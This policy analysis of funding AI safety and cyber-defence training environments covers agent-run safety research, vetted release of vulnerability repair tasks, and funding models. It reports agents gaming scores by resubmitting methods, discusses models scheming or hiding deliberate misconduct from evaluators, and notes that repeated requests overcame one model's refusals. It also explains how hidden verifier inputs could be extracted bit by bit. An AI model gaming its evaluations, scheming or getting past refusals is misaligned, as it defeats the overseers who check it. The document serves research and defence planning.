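The study compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to develop a method, and together they proposed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. That is about 32 hours of agent time, or roughly $130 in model fees at the study's estimate of $4 an hour, not counting the computing for training.

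Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct contest, because the people submitted an idea without seeing any results, while the agents learned from about 150 scored attempts per failure. The agents' best score will also be somewhat inflated, because it is the highest of 150 noisy scores. A fairer test would let people revise their ideas too. Giving agents a human idea as a starting point didn't improve their results, though the agents had already read much of the same literature.

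The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported method. Most involved agents resubmitting the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, it closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. But that trial used Petri for both the target and the final score, so its result is weaker evidence than the tests on unseen benchmarks.

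If these results hold for larger models, it will become easy to find a training method to address any failure that somebody can measure, and good measurements will be scarce by comparison. Chen and colleagues say that their agents have nothing to work towards when a failure has no benchmark. That strengthens the case for paying for safety benchmarks, particularly benchmarks for failures that customers don't notice.

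### Research that people judge badly

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at AISI, accept that AI can do a lot of measurable safety research. They worry about the final step, in which somebody combines the evidence to estimate how likely a new model is to be scheming, meaning pursuing a hidden goal. That estimate depends on tasks with no clear standard of success, where human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one.

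An AI researcher trained on human approval will learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so its remaining mistakes will be the ones they miss. It may also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment a developer might discover its error only after releasing a dangerous model.

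The evidence may also be less independent than it looks, because copies of one AI model may have produced all of it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its model is scheming, and runs ten tests. An honest model always passes, and a scheming one passes each test a quarter of the time. If the tests are independent and the model passes them all, the chance that it is scheming falls to about one in a million. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a faulty assumption that would let any scheming model pass, the chance that the model is scheming falls only to about 9%, and another hundred tests of the same kind would hardly change it.

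Chen and colleagues cite this argument and say that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, so the two papers are compatible. A funder can expect benchmarks to help correct known failures, but higher scores won't show that a model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing how well AI systems forecast sets of related events. These tests would provide known answers for practising this kind of judgement, which requires more than calibration on single questions.

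### The dispute over "safety-adjacent" environments

Some people think paying for safety environments does little for safety, even when the environments work. In 2025, Ryan Kidd of the research training programme MATS posted *AI safety undervalues founders* on the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, replied that encouraging young people to found safety organisations would mostly produce "vaguely safety-adjacent RL environments" for sale to large AI companies. He guessed that these make things worse, and was fairly confident that they don't make things much better.

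Habryka later gave the example of an environment that teaches a model to navigate Wikipedia. He would call this ordinary capability work, even though its maker could say that it reduces false statements. He was more interested in environments that train models to monitor other AI systems. Kidd answered that he knew of only two such startups with roots in AI safety, one of them Mechanize, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more would follow.

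Another commenter defended the environments, but agreed that people who know the field well can usually do something more useful. The commenter argued that real warning signs are easier to see in better-behaved models. If a model writes insecure code by accident in 50 of every 1,000 tasks and on purpose in one, only 2% of the insecure code is deliberate, and an investigator will probably dismiss the deliberate case as another accident. If training cuts the accidents to five, the deliberate share rises to 17%, and there are few enough cases for the developer to investigate them all. The commenter also thought that flattery and false claims of success harm safety research more than capability research, because safety research depends more on judgement.

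The main drawback the commenter saw was that AI companies would look more competent than they are, and that some early accidents that might have alarmed the public wouldn't happen. But the accidents that still happened would be more informative, since nobody could blame them on careless training.

The two sides disagree less about monitoring tasks than about what companies will buy. Habryka's prediction fits the commercial incentives. The defender's argument holds only if training removes accidents without also teaching the model to hide deliberate misconduct, and nobody in the exchange offered evidence on whether it does. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that reduced general ability but not ones that increased it, so their study can't settle the matter either. Before paying for an environment, a funder could train a small model on it and measure the gains in general ability and in skill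 at finding planted errors or hidden behaviours. If general ability rises much more, Habryka's description is probably right.

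## Open publication or release to vetted defenders

A funder who pays for a set of repair tasks has to decide who may use them. Publishing everything lets any developer train on the tasks and any researcher check them for mistakes, but it also helps people who want to train a model for attacks. The alternative is vetted access, which limits release to users whose identity and protective purpose somebody has checked. AI companies already restrict their most capable cyber models this way. A training environment is harder to restrict because developers usually want their own copy to train on, whereas a model can stay on its owner's servers.

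### Releasing the parts separately

A repair environment has four parts that a funder can release separately, and training on it produces a fifth:

- The framework is the general software that starts the isolated machines, connects a model to them and records what it does.
- The tasks are the faulty programs and the instructions.
- The solutions are the official fixes.
- The verifier contains the hidden tests and the inputs that trigger each flaw.
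- The trained model has learned from all of these.

Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, objected to treating disclosure as all or nothing, because people who favour it don't want to reveal every detail. The testing framework is the easiest part to publish, because it saves defenders a lot of repetitive work and teaches attackers very little. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* announced free software for testing AI agents on cyber tasks. A team describes each test in two configuration files, one for the task and one for the machines it runs on, instead of rewriting the set-up code each time. AISI had used the software for several months, on tests ranging from hacking puzzles to simulated infrastructure networks, and published it with examples.

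### When disclosure helps security

Computer security experts often say there is no security through obscurity, while military experts regard secrecy as essential. *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) argues that either side can be right, depending on how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Disclosure helps attackers if it reveals a weakness they would have missed, and defenders if it teaches them a fix or warns more of them. The table gives Swire's name for each combination, with an example from cyber training.

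| | Helps defenders a lot | Helps defenders little |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Open source: the framework | Public domain: an old trigger that anyone can already find |
| Helps attackers a lot | Information sharing: full records of a recent break-in | Military: a working exploit for a flaw that many hospitals haven't patched |

Secrecy works best against a first attack. An attacker who can easily try again learns from each attempt, and hackers can usually make repeated attempts against firewalls and mass-market software. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004) explains that Swire represents the amount learned from each attack with a variable, L.

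Swire concludes that disclosure does most good when many strangers need the information and nobody can send it only to the friendly ones or order them to act on it. Armies are in the opposite position because they know who their soldiers are and can give them orders.

Training environments resemble the military case more than most computer security does, because only a few companies can train a leading model and a funder could contact most of them privately. Far more people might use the finished model for defence, and nobody commands them. Vetting recipients therefore makes more sense for an environment than for the model trained on it, although outsiders also need access to the environment to check it for mistakes.

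### Five ways to release an environment

With full publication, the funder puts every part online, so anyone can train on the tasks or use the triggers to attack people who haven't updated their software. The answers will also end up in the training data of later models, so the tasks will no longer be a reliable test of those models.

The funder could instead delay publication. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the software industry's convention of disclosing a flaw 90 days after its discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes out within those 90 days. Holding back the triggers for a similar time protects people who update promptly. It protects hospitals much less, because they take more than a year on average to install critical updates on their equipment. Attackers can also work out a trigger from the patch before the delay ends, and they can train on the tasks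 once it does.

Withholding only the solutions makes it harder for models to memorise the answers but does little to stop attackers, who want the flaw rather than the fix. The official fixes for open-source software are usually public, so a model with web access can fetch them. Withholding the triggers and hidden tests would do more to stop attackers, but then nobody could score a patch without the funder's help.

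To get a vetted download, an applicant proves who they are, explains what they want the tasks for and signs an agreement. The funder can put a different hidden marker in each copy to trace leaks. Vetting keeps out casual users, but the recipient will still have the copy after its staff change jobs or an intruder gets into its network. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking its copy in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 18% with 10 recipients and about 64% with 50.

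A hosted service lets people use the verifier without getting a copy of it. The user downloads the faulty program, has a model write a patch, and uploads the patch. The service rebuilds the program, tries the attack, runs the hidden tests, and returns a pass or a fail. The funder can see who is using the service and close an account.

Returning only scores doesn't prevent training, because a score is all that reinforcement learning needs from a verifier. But the number of submissions would reveal a training run. Measuring a model with five attempts at each of 1,000 tasks takes 5,000 submissions, while training with 320 attempts at each, the number Mechanize used to estimate computing costs, takes 320,000. A funder could therefore let many people measure their models but allow only vetted developers to train.

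A dishonest user could also extract the secret inputs. The service has to run the uploaded program on the triggering input, so the user could upload a program that passes only if the input's first binary digit is 1, then another that tests the second digit, and so on. A 500-byte file has 4,000 binary digits, so extracting all of it would take 4,000 submissions. Swire describes this kind of repeated attack, and here L is one digit per attempt. A limit of 320 submissions per task would protect more than 90% of the file, unless the user could open more accounts. Even a hosted service therefore needs identity checks, and it shouldn't return detailed error messages, which would reveal more than one digit at a time.

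Some developers may refuse to use a hosted service because they don't want to upload the work of an unreleased model.

### Why a copied environment is hard to control

When a company keeps a model on its own servers, every request passes through its systems. The company can watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards, or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that developers permanently lose these options when they publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

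Publishing an environment has the same effect. Someone with a copy, a model and enough computing power can train on private machines, and nobody else will know. The trained model no longer needs the environment and may show no sign of having learned from it.

A stolen environment is less useful to a criminal than a stolen model, because training takes money and skill. Training on 1,000 tasks would cost $2.4 million at Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 in computing per task, or $320,000 at the lower figure of $320 per task. Most criminals would find it easier to wait for somebody else's model, but a government or an established AI company could afford either amount.

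The most likely way for attackers to benefit is probably to download a model trained on a public environment, which requires no theft. A company that publishes its models' weights could train such a model for ordinary commercial reasons, and a vetting process that checks only for malicious intent would approve that company.

### What openness offers defenders

Outsiders find mistakes that a dataset's builders missed. Sosso, Arora and Spitters, for example, could audit CLEVER because they had its specifications. If a funder shared an environment with only a few developers, it would depend on them to report faults, and other researchers couldn't repeat experiments that used the environment.

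Small organisations have the most to gain from free tools. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that companies and the US government help small businesses, open-source volunteers and local utilities with money and technical expertise, and make some defensive tools open-source. But a local water company doesn't have the staff or computers to use a training environment, so it would benefit more from a model that someone else has trained.

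That model might be an open-weight one. AISI notes that organisations can run such models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change. This matters to a hospital that can't send its network logs to another company. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that vetted users may face limits when they use its cyber models through services where OpenAI can't see what they do with them. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's earlier models. Public repair tasks would let anyone improve open-weight models for defence, though attackers could use the improved models too.

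The best argument for restriction is that a funder can still publish a restricted dataset later, while publication can't be undone. *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), adds that attackers may adopt AI faster than defenders because they face fewer rules and practical constraints. If that is right, releasing a tool to everyone at once gives attackers a head start.

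### How long restriction can help

AISI estimated in mid-2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber skills. Among models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as models released four months earlier. The higher figure comes from simulated networks, including one with about 20 computers where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. There GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released just under seven months before it. AISI has fewer of these networks and considers them weaker evidence. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro rarely refused requests, and repeating a request a few times was enough to overcome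 DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals.

AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If the same lag held, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November. A later test suggests that the hardest skills will take longer. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, on building exploits for 41 flaws in Chrome. It did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models. It also helped with attacks without refusing.

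These estimates cover general cyber skill, not what a model would learn from one environment. But they suggest that restricting an ordinary repair environment would delay attackers by only months, because open-weight models will probably gain the skill anyway. If the lag is four to seven months and a funder takes three months to set up a vetting scheme, defenders would have an advantage for only one to four months. Hospitals and other organisations that are slow to install updates couldn't do much in that time.

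### Vetted access to models

*Asymmetry by Design*, also from IAPS, calls the policy of favouring defenders "differential access" and describes three versions of it. Promote Access means offering lower-risk capabilities openly and encouraging defenders to adopt them. Under Manage Access, a developer controls who gets medium-risk capabilities and gives some defenders priority. Deny by Default restricts the most dangerous capabilities to a select few. A developer should judge defenders by how securely they can use the model and how much other people depend on them.

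IAPS wrote this framework for AI models, and the main schemes that apply it also restrict access to models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, including some in power, water and health care. Each had to meet security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people.

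Anthropic also said hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, Glasswing had reached at most 0.1% of them.

In October 2026 Anthropic merged Glasswing into its wider Cyber Verification Program. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* describes three tiers:

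- Defense, for work such as responding to incidents and analysing malware, is open to applications from security teams, infrastructure operators, open-source maintainers, and researchers who have reported flaws before.
- Red Team adds attacks on systems whose owners have agreed to them. Only organisations can apply.
- Specialized has the fewest restrictions and serves a small group who test systems such as power grids. Anthropic vets its members together with the US government.

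OpenAI began with a broader group when it launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. In April it said it was expanding the scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who passed further checks could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can examine a program without its source code.

Daybreak followed later in the year. Its Blue tier gives verified defenders OpenAI's main models, and its Red tier gives approved organisations specialised cyber models. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak by September. OpenAI also promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, with priority for bodies such as water utilities, local governments, community banks and open-source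 maintainers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that none of the $1 billion is cash.

### Results and complaints

CNA reports that Glasswing's vetted partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* says the partners' figure came from only 33 organisations, and Anthropic believes the true figure is at least five times higher.

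Patching is far behind discovery. Punto Informatico counts just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the number of flaws found, although one patch can fix several. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that hardly any of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details needed to check its claims. By then, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic explained that many reports were still within the 90-day period, that it was probably missing some patches, and that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

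Keeping the details of an unpatched flaw secret is reasonable, but it means outsiders have to trust the company's totals. Schneier also denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding flaws. That seems wrong for cyber skills in general, since AISI counted the model's April results among the largest jumps it had seen.

People outside OpenAI have confirmed some results from its schemes. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* cites a review in which two European Union cyber agencies used several AI models to examine 27 software projects. Maintainers assessed 88 of the reported issues and confirmed 95% of those as genuine. Poland's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to help find six flaws in a manufacturer's router software, then checked that the fixes stopped attacks it had observed.

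Daybreak has drawn complaints that it is too easy to join and that it is too restrictive. In *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, Fernholz interviewed Max Justicz, an engineer with a hobbyist's interest in security, who used Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw that could let hackers take over Ubuntu servers. Justicz said he had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and he thought OpenAI had recently made Blue worse at finding flaws. Security professionals complained that limits on the models hold them back while attackers use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

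Both complaints can be right, because a photo of a licence won't stop a determined criminal, who can use somebody else's, and weakening the model to compensate penalises honest users. OpenAI has since made the highest tier stricter. In November 2026 it released GPT-6 Cyber to some Red customers, and The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that they face extra identity and account security checks and more monitoring.

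Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, an IAPS memo, make five criticisms of Glasswing and Trusted Access for Cyber:

- Access to a model doesn't protect anyone until defenders build it into their daily work, and many lack the staff to do so.
- The schemes seem to involve few federal agencies and infrastructure operators, and developers can't see secret intelligence about threats.
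- They focus on finding flaws, which helps attackers if operators can't then repair them.
- The models are expensive. Mythos costs about 25 times as much to run as smaller models.
- A restricted model is an attractive target, so its safety depends on the security of the developer, its contractors and every partner.

Anthropic's expansion in June and OpenAI's offer to water utilities partly address the second point, and OpenAI's subsidies address the cost for some users. The criticism about repair still looks right, given the 9,300 patches. The warning about security applies at least as strongly to environments, because a funder can't recall a copied dataset the way a developer can cut off a partner that misuses a hosted model.

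### Restricting environments as well as models

Exclusive contracts already keep many commercial environments from the public, but they protect the buyer's investment and don't require the buyer to have a defensive purpose. Anthropic has set a closer precedent by letting security teams that qualify download, on request, the software that helps Claude map a program, search it for flaws and sort the results. However, this software directs a model's work and doesn't train a model.

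IAPS recommends that governments extend differential access to testing facilities by giving researchers working on AI for cyber defence priority access to public testbeds and simulated networks. It also recommends that governments provide standard datasets for measuring both attack and defence skills. A government that already runs such a facility could add a hosted verifier to it, and could vet users more easily than a foundation could.

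### Releasing 1,000 repair tasks

Suppose a foundation owns 1,000 repair tasks, each based on a flaw that the software's developers have already fixed. Each task includes the faulty program, the official fix, hidden tests and an input that triggers a crash. The foundation first checks whether a working trigger is already public and whether most users have installed the fix. Both are true for 650 tasks. The other 350 involve software that people update slowly, such as the programs inside routers and medical equipment.

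It then sets aside a fifth of each group at random as a test set.

| Tasks | Number | Who can use them | What the foundation keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old flaws with public triggers | 520 | Everyone | Nothing |
| Flaws that still threaten many users | 280 | Vetted developers, for training through a hosted verifier | Triggers and hidden tests |
| Test set | 200 | Anyone with a verified account, for measurement only | Triggers and hidden tests |

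Withholding the 520 tasks would hardly slow an attacker. SEC-bench built similar tasks automatically for $0.87 each, so an attacker could produce as many for about $450. Publishing the 520 tasks would give academic researchers and small developers something to train on.

The foundation should first publish a random 30 of the 520 tasks and pay outsiders for each mistake they find. If a tenth of the tasks share a fault, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one of them. The foundation can then correct the other 490 before anyone trains on them. It should also let a few vetted auditors inspect the 280 tasks that the public can't check.

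A training run on the 280 tasks, with 320 attempts at each, would need about 90,000 submissions. The foundation would allow that many only for developers that had proved their identity and shown they could secure their own systems. Measuring a model on the test set, with five attempts at each task, takes 1,000 submissions, so a small quota is enough for everyone else. People who take the test can still save the faulty programs and train on them later, so the foundation should replace some test tasks each year.

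About every six months, the foundation would check whether the restriction on the 280 was still useful. If open-weight models could already repair most of them, training on the tasks would add little to an attacker's model, and the foundation could publish the programs and descriptions. It would withhold the triggers until few vulnerable machines remained, because a router that nobody has updated stays vulnerable however good the latest models are.

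The foundation should treat tasks with complete exploits, like BountyBench's, more strictly and keep them all on a hosted service, partly because they cost more to rebuild.

Its agreement with each vetted developer also has to cover any model trained on the 280 restricted tasks. Otherwise the developer could publish the model's weights. The triggers would still be secret, but anyone could download the model and use whatever attack skill it had gained from them.

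## How funders and governments can pay, and what it costs

A company that builds a training environment can sell it to several developers, or charge one developer more for exclusive use. A funder who wants to publish the environment has to compensate the company for the sales it would lose. The funder could also pay a team in advance to build one, offer a prize for the best result or, if it is a government, require companies to hand over data. These methods differ in what the money buys and in who bears the loss if the work fails.

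### Seven ways to pay

| Method | What the funder pays for | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A team's time | Mostly the funder, who pays even if nothing useful results |
| Commissioned benchmark | A finished product that meets a specification | The builder if it falls short, the funder if nobody uses it |
| Prize | The best result | The entrants, most of whom spend money and win nothing |
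| Purchase for free release | An environment or dataset that already exists | The builder before the sale, the funder afterwards |
| Advance commitment to buy | Future tasks that pass an agreed test | The builder, until the tasks pass |
| Data-sharing mandate | Enforcement and secure storage | The organisations that hand over their data |
| Public compute | Time on computers | The funder loses the computing, and researchers lose their time |

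Grants are best for work whose results nobody can specify beforehand. A funder couldn't write a good delivery test for a dataset of strategic lies, for example, because researchers still disagree about how to prove that a model is lying. Prizes need a clear way to pick the winner. They also don't pay for work after the competition ends, and the systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge proved hard for anyone but their developers to run.

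With an advance commitment, a funder promises to buy something that doesn't exist yet if it passes an agreed test. Donors have used such a promise to get drug companies to supply pneumococcal vaccines to poor countries. Suppose a foundation offers $1,000 each for up to 2,000 tasks in which a model adapts a security patch to an older version of a program. A task qualifies if its verifier accepts the correct patch and rejects a set of bad ones, and if the best current model succeeds in 2–50% of its attempts. If nobody delivers a qualifying task, the foundation keeps its $2 million. But a vendor could meet this test with 2,000 nearly identical tasks, so the foundation would have to require variety too. Most environment startups are small and may need some of the money in advance, which moves part of the risk back to the funder.

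Buying something that already exists lets the funder inspect it first. A project called CTD Commons is buying regulatory records from failed drug programmes. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) says the project will publish the records so that other researchers can learn from the failures. *OpenAI finance la constitution de bases de données médicales* (Entrevue) reports that the project received $500,000 and expects to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a non-exclusive copy of each set of records. At $20,000 to $50,000 per set, the grant would buy 10 to 25 sets if none of it went on staff. The project already has three sets, but two other bids failed in 2026.

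A working vendor of environments would want more money than a failed drug company, which has little other use for its records. Publishing a task ends the vendor's other sales of it, just as an exclusive contract does. Exclusivity multiplies the price by four or five, so a task that sells for $500 without it might cost $2,000 to $2,500 to publish. Funders may find cheaper tasks at startups that are closing down.

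A government could instead require companies to share records of break-ins, perhaps as a condition of public contracts. Some companies would respond by investigating less so that they had less to share. The requirement would probably work better if the government also paid for investigations to be finished.

Public compute mainly helps academics and small companies that have good tasks but can't afford to train on them. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the Alignment Project, a research fund led by AISI, would offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

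### The TELOS proposal

IFP wants the US government to set up an office that commissions AI benchmarks and long-term scientific challenges. It calls the office TELOS, for Targeted Evaluations for Long-term Objectives in Science. A one-year pilot would start inside an existing agency, such as the standards agency NIST, with about ten programme managers. In the first three months, officials from several agencies and outside experts would choose five topics. Outside teams would then build and run the benchmarks, and TELOS would host a public leaderboard for each.

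IFP's pilot would cost $50 million, or $10 million per benchmark. It budgets $5 million for each of five benchmarks and another $25 million for staff, workshops and expert advice. The figures IFP cites for comparison are lower. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company, took 3,000 hours of work, worth nearly $1 million. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, offered $500,000 in prizes. Neither figure is the full cost. A budget of $5 million per benchmark should leave room for maintenance, but IFP doesn't set aside a sum for it.

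IFP designed TELOS for science and national priorities in general. Its main example is predicting which drugs will succeed in late-stage trials. Cyber defence agents and tools for understanding AI models appear only in a list of possible topics. TELOS would also pay for benchmarks, and a developer can report scores on a benchmark without training on similar tasks.

IFP argues for a government role on the grounds of incentives, expertise and credibility. On incentives, it argues that benchmarks tend to follow commercial uses, so companies may neglect subjects such as the risk that AI escalates an international crisis. Companies that do build such tests may keep them private. The incentives argument is the strongest of the three because it explains why both building the tests and publishing them might need public money.

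Civil servants also know things that outsiders can't easily learn, for instance about weaknesses in power grids or cyberattacks by other states. That is a good reason for government to commission tests of intrusion detection, but a weaker reason for it to commission forecasting questions or proofs, where outsiders have as much expertise.

Finally, IFP argues that government backing would make a benchmark more prominent. Small private teams launched FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, and IFP reasons that a government could do even better. But those examples also suggest that a good, difficult benchmark will attract attention without a government's help. Official backing could also do harm if it made people slower to abandon a benchmark after an audit found serious errors.

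TELOS would choose topics that are important, difficult and neglected. IFP also wants problems with the features that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks make a problem well suited to AI: a vast number of possible solutions, a clear measure of success, and either plenty of data or a reliable simulator. Adapting patches has all these features. Deciding whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals has no clear measure of success, so TELOS might pass over it, even though the shortage of tasks is probably larger there.

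### What $5 million buys

At the usual price of $200 to $2,000 per task, $5 million buys 2,500 to 25,000 training tasks before overheads. A developer must then pay for the computing to train on them. The table uses Mechanize's estimate of $2,400 per task and the figure of $320 for cheaper attempts.

| | 2,500 tasks at $2,000 | 25,000 tasks at $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Funder's cost | $5 million | $5 million |
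| Developer's cost at $2,400 per task | $6 million | $60 million |
| Developer's cost at $320 per task | $0.8 million | $8 million |
| Combined cost per task, higher estimate | $4,400 | $2,600 |
| Combined cost per task, lower estimate | $2,320 | $520 |

Cheap tasks are less of a bargain once the cost of training on them is included. On the higher estimate, an expensive task then costs only 1.7 times as much as a cheap one, so it's the better buy if a model learns more than 1.7 times as much from it. On the lower estimate, the model would have to learn about 4.5 times as much. A developer also seems unlikely to spend $60 million training on tasks it didn't ask for, so if a funder bought 25,000 cheap ones, most would probably go unused.

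Overheads as high as those of TELOS would halve the number of tasks. Realistic copies of software cost extra, up to about $300,000 each.

The tasks also need repair and replacement. Suppose each one costs $1,000 to buy and $200 to have an outsider check. A third turn out to be faulty, roughly as in OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, and cost $500 each to fix. A sound task then costs about $1,370 on average. With $5 million, a funder could buy 5,000 tasks without checking, repairing or replacing any. The same money would maintain about 2,200 tasks for three years if a third became too easy each year and had to be replaced, or about 1,200 if all of them had to be replaced every year.

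All of these figures except the purchase price are guesses, but a funder who spends the whole budget on the first purchase will have no money left to fix mistakes. The contract could require the builder to fix faulty tasks for free during the first year, though the builder would probably charge more to cover that.

### What funders were paying for in 2026

Most of the money that funders announced in 2026 pays for research in general or for access to existing models. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety*, which aims to fill gaps left by the market, clearly pays for environments. According to University at Albany's *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, the other funders include ARIA and Google DeepMind, and the maximum award is $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier. The call, as quoted by the grants directory Granted AI, seeks testbeds where many AI agents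 interact over long periods, with realistic tools and economic limits. Researchers would mainly use these to study how agents behave together, though a developer could probably adapt one for training. The $10 million also has to cover the call's other topics.

IFP is looking for people to develop benchmarks and training environments for formal verification, as part of its January 2026 call for new Launch Sequence projects. It pays authors $10,000 for a published plan and introduces them to philanthropic funders, who have to provide the project's budget. This can work, as The Great Refactor has won its author grants to explore founding a non-profit.

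OpenAI's cyber security grants come close to paying for ground-truth datasets. At launch, they covered projects that collect and label defenders' data for training, according to SecurityWeek. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program* lists awards of $10,000 to $1 million and says that offensive projects aren't eligible.

The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has the best-funded data programme, but it is for medicine. In September 2026, the foundation announced more than $125 million for public health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026). One grant goes to OpenADMET, which will produce open datasets, benchmarks and blinded competitions on how the body absorbs drugs. A funder could do the same for intrusion detection, publishing some incidents for training and keeping others secret for the competition.

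The foundation also has a programme closer to differential development. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba said the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for cyber defence, AI model safety, preventing engineered pandemics, and research on how AI affects young people. He didn't give a breakdown, so the share for training tasks could be large or zero.

Several programmes mainly support broader research:

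- The Alignment Project has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*. ARIA is one of its backers.
- Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it for global health. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes the foundation's $36.6 million grant to Redwood Research for work on AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) adds that it has also paid for the hacking benchmark Cybench and for tools to verify AI-written code.
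- Schmidt Sciences offers up to $1 million, or $1 million to more than $5 million, for projects lasting one to three years, as *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* explains.
- The Foresight Institute gives about $5 million a year and is interested in automated forecasting. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* says it has also funded realistic hacking exercises for testing language models.

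Among American agencies, DARPA has paid for environments most directly, through CASTLE and the AI Cyber Challenge. The contest's prizes had all been paid out by 2025. DARPA is also working on tools for formalising mathematics, according to IFP. CAISI contributes mainly by testing models itself, as it did with Kimi K3.

The largest commitment to cyber defence, OpenAI's $1 billion, pays for using models, not training them. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) describes it as six months of subsidised access. In December, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business offered up to a further $25 million in credits, at $50,000 per organisation, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Unveils $25 Million AWS Credit Initiative*. The full amount would cover 500 organisations.

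### Tests before paying

A funder can rule out many bad projects cheaply by asking a few questions before paying for thousands of tasks:

1. Is somebody else about to do the work?
2. Does a current model sometimes succeed?
3. Can outsiders find bad work that passes the verifier?
4. Has a developer agreed in writing to train on the tasks and report the results?
5. Does a small training run improve the protective skill more than the matching attack skill?
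6. Will the tasks still be hard enough when they arrive?

IFP's call already requires applicants to explain why the market won't solve the problem quickly enough. A funder should check the answer against what companies are doing. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI spent $1.2 million scanning Linux and preparing patches for 948 potential flaws. That is about $1,270 per potential flaw. An OpenAI researcher said the company was donating a significant amount of its computing to such work. A grant to find more flaws in Linux would probably duplicate OpenAI's work.

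Getting flaws fixed looks more neglected. Exame found that OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits had recorded 1,995 findings by 25 October, but 1,316 had no patch yet and maintainers had accepted only 466 patches. Trail of Bits reviewed more than 130 accepted changes and found that they introduced 21 new faults, 16 of which affected how the software worked and none of which broke a security protection. A funder could use these cases to build tasks that penalise patches for breaking something else.

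Checking whether a model sometimes succeeds costs little. Giving it 200 attempts at each of 30 sample tasks would cost $6,000 at $1 per attempt and $45,000 at $7.50. For the third question, the funder could pay a reward for each bad solution that passes. The training run costs more because it needs a comparison model and a secure place to test attack skills.

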